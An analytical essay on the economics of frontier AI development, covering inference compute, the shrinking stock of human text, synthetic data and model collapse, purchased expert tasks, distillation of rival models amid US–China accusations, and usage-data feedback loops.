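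Chips matter more for difficult problems. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Suppose Ash and Birch run equally good models, but Ash has ten times the inference capacity. Birch can make 10 attempts per problem and Ash can make 100.

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved with 10 attempts | Solved with 100 attempts | Solved with 1,000 attempts |
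|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If inference becomes ten times cheaper, Birch can afford 100 attempts at each problem and Ash 1,000. Birch gains a great deal and catches up with Ash on problems that a model solves one time in ten. But on problems that a model solves one time in a thousand, Ash's lead in the chance of finding a solution grows from 9 percentage points to 53. Ash's advantage is now on harder problems, which are likely to be the ones a frontier model can learn something new from.

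Birch could close part of the gap by choosing its problems more carefully or by renting extra inference. But the compute shortage makes renting expensive, while a developer that owns its chips pays only what the tokens cost to produce.

Ash can use its extra attempts only if it can tell which ones are correct. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers would let through about ten wrong solutions for every correct one. Paying for more attempts would not improve that ratio without a better checker.

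## How far can model-generated data replace human data?

Developers would have less reason to generate text if they had enough human text to train on. In the most commonly cited estimate, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (*Will we run out of data?*, 2024). They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

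### How much text is left

The 300 trillion estimate includes repeated training on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues start with roughly 510 trillion tokens on the pages in Google's index and judge that 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on. If a fifth qualifies, about 100 trillion tokens remain. The rest of the estimate comes from training on each token up to five times. But Tramel's limit for mixture-of-experts models, which now include all frontier models, is about two passes, so the stock for those models may be closer to 200 trillion.

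The period given in the forecast has begun, and the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index still cites the forecast, according to Data Stewards. But known training sets are well short of the limit. The largest had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and would have reached nearly 60 trillion by 2026 at the 2.4-fold annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. No published set that Tramel charted in February 2026 exceeds about 40 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues also expected training a model on the whole stock to take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

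Most open developers start from Common Crawl, which holds about 130 trillion tokens before filtering and about 15 trillion usable ones by Tramel's estimate. A developer with a 20-trillion-token training set has therefore probably used most of the usable text already. A company that keeps its own index of the web, such as Google, may have several times as much.

Researchers disagree about how much the shortage matters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pretraining would end because "we have but one internet". In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that the step from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any he had seen. Both may be partly right. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), limits on data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, but new techniques such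 as reinforcement learning kept progress at the same pace in 2025.

OpenAI may be the clearest case of a lab improving its flagship models without a better pretraining run. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, it did this for 18 months.

### Why cheap models need more text

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, the best model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is known as the "Chinchilla" rule.

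Developers now use far more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. The example model from the first section has 200 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, or 75 tokens per parameter. Under the rule, the same $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would train a model with about 390 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. That larger model would score slightly better, but every answer would take nearly twice as much compute. A developer that expects billions of requests therefore prefers the smaller model, which needs about twice as much text.

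Researchers call this overtraining. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on nearly 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a profit-seeking developer might sensibly go that far with its main models too. Overtraining by a factor of five would use up the text by 2027, and a factor of 100 would have used it up by 2025. Pursuing cheap inference is therefore one cause of the shortage.

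Training a model on the same text again is a poor substitute for new text, because the model can increasingly predict the text from memory and learns less from each pass. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 suggest that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size, and reaching the upper end would take an impractical number of passes. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert trains on only a fraction of the tokens, so repetition does harm sooner.

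A developer that has run out of text can still use more compute by training a larger model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could deliver as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in compute with enough data, after which the gains level off. But the larger model makes inference more expensive.

### Does generated text teach as well as web text?

Most controlled comparisons test rewritten web pages. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 model variants to study synthetic pretraining data. According to Tramel's summary, models trained only on generated text did no better than models trained only on Common Crawl, but a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text made models learn 5 to 10 times as fast. Rewritten text did no harm even in large amounts, while textbook passages that a model wrote from scratch made results worse once they formed a large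 share.

In *BeyondWeb*, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset, to reach the same accuracy it reached with 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb's rewritten data. Tramel estimates that training on RedPajama took $8.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and that BeyondWeb took about a seventh as much, $1.25 \times 10^{21}$, including the compute a 3-billion-parameter model used to generate the data. At the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, seven times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to about 66%.

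Some of that gain probably comes from choosing better pages before rewriting them, and DatologyAI, which ran the comparison, sells this kind of data. The type of rewriting also matters. Models scored 46.2% when the generator continued web pages, 46.7% when it summarised them and 50.4% with BeyondWeb's mixture of methods.

A budget of 180 billion tokens is also about an eightieth of a frontier training set, so a head start at that scale might disappear over a longer run. But Maini and colleagues found that models trained on several kinds of rewritten text kept improving even at 50 times the Chinchilla amount of data, while models trained on only one kind plateaued. Nobody has published the same comparison at frontier scale.

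Rewriting documents can also help a model remember facts that appear only a few times on the web, though the documents must contain those facts. Lin and colleagues (2025) at Meta had a model study documents in several ways, such as drawing up timelines, concept maps and mnemonics. According to Tramel, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting text matched the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at recalling obscure facts.

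### What developers disclose

Open developers have moved from small experiments to trillions of generated tokens, but most of their training text is still human-written. Microsoft trained Phi-1 on about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks in 2023. For Phi-4, at the end of 2024, it used about 400 billion generated tokens, about 40% of the total. Generated text makes up 30% of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset and about 40% of the data for Arcee's Trinity Large. Alibaba generated trillions of tokens for Qwen3.

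These shares are close to the one third that worked best for Kang and colleagues. They cover pretraining only.

Closed developers publish little about their training data. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data because OpenAI and Google had not reported even the size of the models' training sets. It is also unclear how much generated data OpenAI used to train GPT-5, or at which stage. The public evidence on generated data therefore comes mostly from developers with much less compute than the leading companies.

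### Model collapse

The best-known argument against generated data comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and then the text became increasingly uniform, an effect they called model collapse.

Sampling alone can remove rare topics from training data. Suppose one web page in a thousand covers a rare topic, and a model writes 1,000 pages to train its successor. The chance that none of them covers the topic is $(1-0.001)^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model in the series can learn about it. Models also tend to produce common material more often than it occurred in their training data, so the share of rare material gradually shrinks even in a very large sample.

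A simple model shows why keeping human text changes the outcome. Let $p$ be the share of some rare material in human text and $q_t$ its share in the training data of generation $t$. If a fraction $r$ of each training set is human text, and each model reproduces the rare material at a fraction $s$ of the rate it saw, then

$$q_{t+1} = r\,p + (1-r)\,s\,q_t$$

With $s = 0.8$ and no human text, the rare material shrinks by a fifth each time and only 11% of it is left after ten generations. If 60% of every training set is human text, roughly the proportion in Trinity Large, the share instead settles at

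$$q = \frac{r\,p}{1-(1-r)s} = \frac{0.6\,p}{0.68} \approx 0.88\,p$$

The models lose some rare material, but the loss stops. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) likewise found that collapse does not occur when developers add generated data to real data instead of replacing the real data. Having a model rewrite human pages should also lose less than having it write freely, since each new page starts from a human one.

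A reliable check can make human examples unnecessary, as it did for AlphaZero. Google DeepMind also trained AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, entirely on generated problems. But a checker that only tests correctness will accept a hundred nearly identical proofs, so the developer has to ensure variety separately.

Collapse could also happen by accident, as people post generated text online and developers unknowingly collect it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is about 36.5 trillion words a year, close to the paper's estimate for all the high-quality text in Common Crawl. Most of those words probably stay in private chats. Older web archives remain available, so developers can keep mixing in text written before chatbots were widely used.

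### Why mathematics and code gain most

In mathematics and code, generated data can add skills as well as reinforce what the web already contains. Akter and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, 80% general text and 20% reasoning data in mathematics, science and code. Tramel reports that it scored 50% on code after pretraining, compared with 41% for the baseline. The difference grew with further training, and after reinforcement learning the model scored 32% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 13% for the baseline.

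Rewriting existing code also helps. Fujii and colleagues (2025) used a model to rewrite programs, and training on the rewritten programs gave a score 17 points higher on HumanEval, another programming test, than only filtering out bad code.

Code has a large advantage because programmers have already written tests that can check a model's work. Kourabi and Patel describe how the builders of SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and used a language model to work out how to install each project. The builders kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original set. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model. Developers can make more tasks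 by having a model insert bugs into working programs.

Legal and medical work does not come with such tests. *Will we run out of data?* noted in 2024 that generated data had proved reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, and that it was unclear whether this success would extend to ordinary language. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that nobody can verify the quality of synthetic data in open-ended fields and that it lacks the linguistic variety of human writing. The first claim is too strong, because a lawyer can grade a contract or write criteria for a model to apply, though this costs far more than running a test and leaves more room for disagreement.

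Even in programming, tests measure only part of the skill. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, and one researcher told them that many solutions may pass the tests while some make better design choices. Another interviewee said mathematics tasks are easy to create but the skill transfers less well to other work. An AI developer that succeeds on checkable problems may therefore still lack data for much of what customers pay for.

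### What developers still buy from people

Forethought distinguishes between the amount of data, its quality and its coverage, meaning whether it includes a given skill. Models can increase the amount of good text by rewriting existing text. Coverage is harder to improve because much skilled work leaves no record beyond the finished product. For example, an AI developer can find plenty of completed financial models but few records of how an analyst builds one in Excel. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such demonstrations.

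Paying people to write ordinary text for training would make no economic sense. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers instead buy small amounts of difficult work, increasingly as tasks and environments for reinforcement learning.

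In January 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, though rare software tasks reached $20,000. Simple replicas of websites cost about $20,000 each, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of Slack, the workplace chat program. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. If a task costs $1,000, human work accounts for about 30% of the combined cost. A poor task also wastes that compute, which gives developers a financial reason to buy good ones.

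Tasks also become less useful as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task it always completes or always fails, because the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. Interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task at around 70%. A developer can reuse a replica of a website for years, but needs harder tasks for each stronger model. Several interviewees said the main difficulty is producing more tasks without losing quality. Finding experts is easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they don't simply use a chatbot.

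Rising demand has made human data a large business. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Developers of foundation models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, paid 91% of it. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor pays 60–70% of its billings to its contractors, more than $4 million a day.

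Mercor also uses a lot of AI. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries. Mercor had about 400 full-time employees in July. If they earned $300,000 on average, it would spend about $360 million a year on inference, a quarter of what it pays its contractors.

The Verge's *Feeding the machine* gives a rough estimate, from investors and industry insiders, of over $10 billion in spending on training data in 2025, nearly all from about five companies. The revenues of the best-known sellers add up to far less. Mercor took in about $360 million in 2025. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at nearly $1 billion, and Scale AI had about $1.4 billion in 2024, before other developers largely stopped using it because Meta had absorbed most of it. Either the $10 billion includes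 many smaller vendors and the developers' own teams, or it is too high.

The figures for Anthropic are just as far apart. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by a venture capital firm, puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions a year. Even $1 billion would be a ninth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

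Data can limit progress even when it takes up a small share of the budget, but spending alone gives a developer little protection from rivals, who can hire the same vendors. Barber and Denain report that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as shared ones. At that rate, exclusive rights to a $1,000 task would cost more than the compute to train on it, and rivals could still commission a similar task.

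Chinese developers can buy human expertise too. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments contributed a lot to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Investors in China are also trying to set up cheaper local vendors. Chinese companies can get human expertise much more easily than the best chips, although they need compute to train on it.

Licensed and private records are harder to share. Tramel estimates that social media and forum operators can license perhaps 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and publishers of books, news and academic work 0.1 to 1 trillion. Medical and legal records are even scarcer. These amounts are small compared with Common Crawl, so a developer would buy them mainly for knowledge that the open web lacks.

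Private messages and social media posts are far more plentiful, at around a quadrillion tokens each. But using them would violate people's privacy, and rival companies control them. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

The records inside ordinary companies may matter more, since they show how people do their jobs. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that developers have exhausted all human data, pointing out that nearly all of today's models were built on the public web. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, developers would have about 300 years of experience in that occupation to train on. So far, AI companies usually win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought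 expects more deals in which a developer trains a model on a company's records for that company's use alone. The customer would then keep most of the advantage from its data.

Some of these records are sold when companies fail. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which they can turn into programming tasks.

It is less certain how long developers will need human experts. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He had a commercial interest in this claim, as he was announcing $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion. Forethought expects experts to become less useful once models outperform them. Developers could then no longer buy better demonstrations, and would have to use compute to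 have models search for better answers and build harder tasks. People might still write the tests for a while, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

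## Does training on a rival's outputs erase its lead?

A developer that can't afford many experts or long searches for good answers can still learn from the models of companies that can. Distillation uses the answers of a strong model (the teacher) to train a weaker one (the student). Companies often distil their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed because the student may gain skills that the competitor paid to develop.

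### How a student learns from a teacher

Training adjusts the student's parameters, $\theta$, to make the teacher's answers more probable. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log q_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1})$$

where $x_i$ is question $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the teacher's answer, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to that token. Pretraining minimises the same quantity on web text, so distillation needs better text but no new technique. A developer that has the teacher's parameters can also match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every other possible token, which teaches the student more per answer. A company using a rival's closed model normally sees only the finished text.

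Suppose Ash's model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts before reinforcement learning (RL) and half the time afterwards. Each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, which cost $2 at the $20 per million tokens assumed earlier. Ash's first correct solution therefore costs about $2,000, while Birch can get one from Ash's finished model for about $4. This shortcut has become more valuable as RL has grown. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now spend more than half of their compute on RL-related methods, up from 5% in early 2024.

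Distillation also takes little text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, or 5,000 tokens for each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on those tokens once takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1.

DeepSeek's student models were Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already pretrained. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's on two mathematics tests and on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

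| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost most of it on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Scores on science questions probably fall more because the questions require facts as well as methods, and a small model can store fewer facts. Even the largest student scored nine points below R1 on GPQA. It uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1 but has only 32 billion in total, compared with R1's 671 billion. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher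 could have the same broad range of abilities.

Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's parameters, its training data or the environments it trained in. The student learns only from the questions someone thought to ask. It also sees mostly successful work, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which matters on long tasks. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many environments. A follower therefore still has to build environments and find the compute to train in them.

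### The accusations and the denials

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the alleged total at about 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. Most of MiniMax's exchanges were on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it took to distil R1. Lambert judged that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

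Anthropic made larger claims in September, reporting that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million exchanges on software engineering and other long tasks to Alibaba. If those exchanges were as long as MiniMax's seem to have been, they would total more than a trillion tokens. OpenAI also said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

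The US government has sided with the companies. The White House made similar accusations in an April memo, and on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3, its flagship since July, to changes in the model's architecture and denies that distillation was the cause. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded", according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026). Chinese regulators defended distillation itself, telling US officials in July that it is a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation. The regulators said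 they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it has an interest in the outcome. Its *2028* (2026) asks for tighter chip controls and a law making such "distillation attacks" clearly illegal. Reuters provides independent evidence that the practice is common. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that researchers and companies were using American models to write training data for Qwen and other systems. The review doesn't establish how much any flagship model gained. Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of distillation, because a model could learn to do so from chatbot conversations on the web.

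### How many months is distillation worth?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has complained that people who call distillation decisive rarely quantify its effect. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, for example, argues that without distillation the American lead "might be far larger than seven months" but does not estimate how much larger. Its main evidence is that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, which it says fits repeated copying better than independent innovation. But the lag would also stay constant if both sides improved at the same rate and the ratio between their compute did not change. Epoch AI thinks this is roughly what happened.

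According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers can use about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. From how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation lets Chinese developers make up 6.5 of those months.

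The 13 months can be checked with a simple formula. If the leader has $G$ times the follower's compute, and the effective compute behind the best models (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows $g$-fold a year, the follower should trail by

$$L = 12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln g} \text{ months}$$

A 16-fold gap and a 13-month lag imply that $g$ is about 13. Fogelson and colleagues assumed 11.4, which gives a lag of about 14 months, so IFP's figure is reasonable if effective compute has grown that fast.

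By Epoch AI's estimates, the compute in OpenAI's flagship training runs grew only about threefold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, effective compute grew about fivefold a year, and the 16-fold compute gap equals 21 months of growth. At the top of the ranges that Bengio and colleagues report, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and the gap equals 10 months. The actual lag is about 6.5 months, so followers must have made up 3 to 14 months by some means.

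IFP attributes all 6.5 recovered months to distillation and none to other ways a follower can catch up. ChinaTalk lists several, including published research, stolen secrets, and datasets and RL environments that vendors sell more cheaply a few months after the leaders first buy them. If those matter much, either distillation recovers less than 6.5 months or the compute gap accounts for a lag of more than 13.

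Recovering half of the lead is equivalent to multiplying the follower's compute by four, the square root of 16, which is in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. Besides R1, Epoch AI considered Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods behind it. It also considered OpenAI's small models, which do nearly as well as the large ones in some comparisons. For example, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

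The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on the R1 experiments. Those experiments measured mathematics and science questions, while much of the alleged copying concerns coding. DeepSeek also had R1's full reasoning to train on, but American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning.

| Estimate | Chinese lag with distillation | Chinese lag without it | Other changes assumed |
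|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's compute calculation, according to ChinaTalk | 6.5 months | 13 months | None |
| IFP's 2026 policy report | 8 months | 15 months | None |
| Saif Khan, a policy analyst cited by Hindustan Times | 3–6 months | Almost double | None |
| ChinaTalk's own estimate | 6–7 months | 13–14 months | No other learning from American developers |
| Anthropic | At least several months | 12–24 months | Tighter chip controls |

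IFP's two estimates aren't very consistent. Its policy report uses a smaller compute gap, tenfold instead of 16-fold, but gives a longer lead without distillation. At the growth rate implied by the first estimate, a tenfold gap would mean a lead of only about 11 months. The report's extra seven months come from "a US industry estimate" that IFP does not explain, and American companies benefit from a high number.

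### Can the leaders stop it?

American developers' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on model outputs. But Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, and a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that US sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft.

Developers can also detect and block rivals' collection of their models' outputs. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, which would be $1.7–2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026. Blocking one company also does little if another Chinese developer has already learned the same skills, because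 gains spread from one Chinese developer to the others, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Hiding a model's reasoning keeps some of the most useful training text from rivals. It works best on problems where the visible answer reveals little, such as a mathematics question whose answer is one number. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

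Hiding a model's reasoning protects a lead in coding even less, because the leader can't hide the work that customers pay for. A customer who asks an agent to repair a program has to receive the repaired program, and usually sees the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. A rival can train on those actions, check the code with tests and continue with its own RL.

Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, so a leader could keep its best model to itself or offer it to only a few customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But the leader would then give up income while paying for the next model, and a new ability sells at a premium for only a few months. Holding a model back also protects little if another American company sells one that is nearly as good, so companies would have to act together. IFP recommends protecting them from antitrust claims when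 they share information about distillation.

Chip controls may reinforce these restrictions. IFP argues that a small student model gains less from a large teacher than a bigger student would, as the R1 results suggest, so limiting the size of the models that Chinese companies can train also limits what they can copy. Anthropic says that a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. If they are right, developers still need an expensive base model to make a cheap copy.

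### Is the Chinese lag growing again?

In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models seemed to be catching up with the best closed models. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading ones four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. That month Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. By mid-September it was ninth, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

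By November, however, reports suggested that Chinese models could fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that their lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* describes possible delays at two leading Chinese developers. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source said new US restrictions could delay the model until early 2027 or beyond. At Moonshot, losing all overseas computing could stretch the wait between major releases from about six months to over a year, according to someone who knows how the company works.

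A late release alone lengthens the lag. If GLM-5.5 arrives in March instead of November, a five-month gap could grow to nine months before anyone knows how good the new model is. The reports are therefore better evidence that Chinese releases are slowing than that Chinese developers are falling behind technically.

It will also be hard to tell which American measure caused the delays, because the restrictions on renting chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened access to their models. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects the limits on distillation to hurt first because they affect post-training, which developers use to improve models between flagship releases. He expects the chip limits to have a major effect on pretraining for the flagships. If he is right, the smaller updates should disappoint before the next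 flagship models do.

### Can a copier take the lead?

AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude's existing abilities could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude. The Information instead reported that ByteDance imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House.

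A lab that copies each new model can't avoid some delay, because it can't start until the model is released. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies' practice of holding models back before release adds about two months to their true lead. If Birch then needs three months to collect Ash's outputs and train on them, it will be five months behind when its model comes out. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports a similar delay, with Chinese equivalents arriving about four to six months after an American release. Better copying could shorten Birch's three months but not the two months in which Ash's model is secret.

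Still, a student can surpass its teacher on some tasks. Birch could collect answers from several American models, keep only the ones that pass a test, and train a model that combines their strengths. It could then continue with its own RL and use the compute it saved to develop new methods. Epoch AI agrees that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. But once Birch moves beyond what the teachers can do, it has to make its own discoveries, as Ash does, but with fewer chips.

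Chinese developers have made important discoveries despite their shortage of chips, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation. But American developers can also use published methods like this one.

Chinese developers' dependence on American models also means their progress would slow if American companies stopped releasing better ones. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the true gap might barely change. This is less likely to hold for a long pause, because Chinese developers could use their own compute to surpass the last model they had copied.

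Distillation may help a company pass American rivals that are spending heavily to stay in third or fourth place, even if it can't take that company past Anthropic or OpenAI. In July, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Moonshot's Kimi K3, which put Moonshot ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, all of which have far more compute.

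## Does wider use of a model help its developer build the next one?

Anthropic and OpenAI must keep building better models to stay ahead of companies that copy their outputs. Their customers could help them do this with data or money. A developer can see from usage where its model fails and train the next model on those failures. It can also spend customers' payments on chips, researchers and experts.

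### When usage data give a lasting lead

Investors call the route through data a data feedback loop: more users produce more usage data, which improves the model, which attracts more users. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright modelled such loops in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). Roughly, the value of company $i$'s product to a customer is

$$v_i = s_i + f_i(N_i)$$

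where $s_i$ is what the product would be worth without any customer data, $N_i$ is the number of customers the company has learned from, and $f_i$ is its learning curve, which rises and then flattens. Each sale brings in data as well as money, so companies have a reason to cut prices early, even below cost.

Suppose customer data can add at most 3 points of value to a developer's product. Ash has a base model worth 10 and has learned all it can from its customers, so its product is worth 13. A rival, Birch, enters with no customer data but a better base model, worth 12. Birch's product is worse at first, but it will be worth 15 once Birch has learned as much as Ash, and Birch can sell cheaply until then. Ash's data therefore give it only a temporary lead. Frontier developers release better base models several times a year, so a lead from usage data has to be large to outlast a rival's next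 release.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. Wider use can lead to a better model only through learning across users. An assistant that remembers a company's codebase becomes more useful to that company and harder for it to leave, but this doesn't improve the next model.

*When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020) discusses how soon the returns from more data flatten, how fast the data go out of date, and whether rivals can copy the resulting improvements. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits in a few days, so having the most data gives its maker little advantage. Driver-assistance systems keep improving with more data because accidents often happen in rare situations.

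AI models get both common and rare requests. Suppose a developer needs about 100 examples of a type of request to improve its model. One developer, Ash, logs a billion conversations, and another, Birch, logs 100 million. If the request comes up once in 10,000 conversations, both have far more examples than they need. If it comes up once in ten million, Ash has 100 and Birch has 10. Ash's larger user base helps only with requests that come up between once in a million and once in ten million conversations, because both developers have enough examples of more common requests and neither has enough of rarer ones. Ash gains a lot if customers will pay for a model that handles requests in that range well, for example because they include unusual faults in a bank's payment system.

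Old logs also lose value. If a log keeps a fraction $r$ of its value each year, then after $t$ years a newcomer with as much yearly usage as an established leader will have a fraction $1 - r^t$ of the leader's useful data.

| Value a log keeps after a year | Newcomer's data after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% of the leader's | 19% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
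| 25% | 75% | 94% | 98% |

AI logs probably belong near the bottom of this table. A record of last year's model failing at a task is of little use once the new model can do it, just as reinforcement learning tasks stop being useful once a model always completes them. Attracting that much usage is the harder problem for a newcomer.

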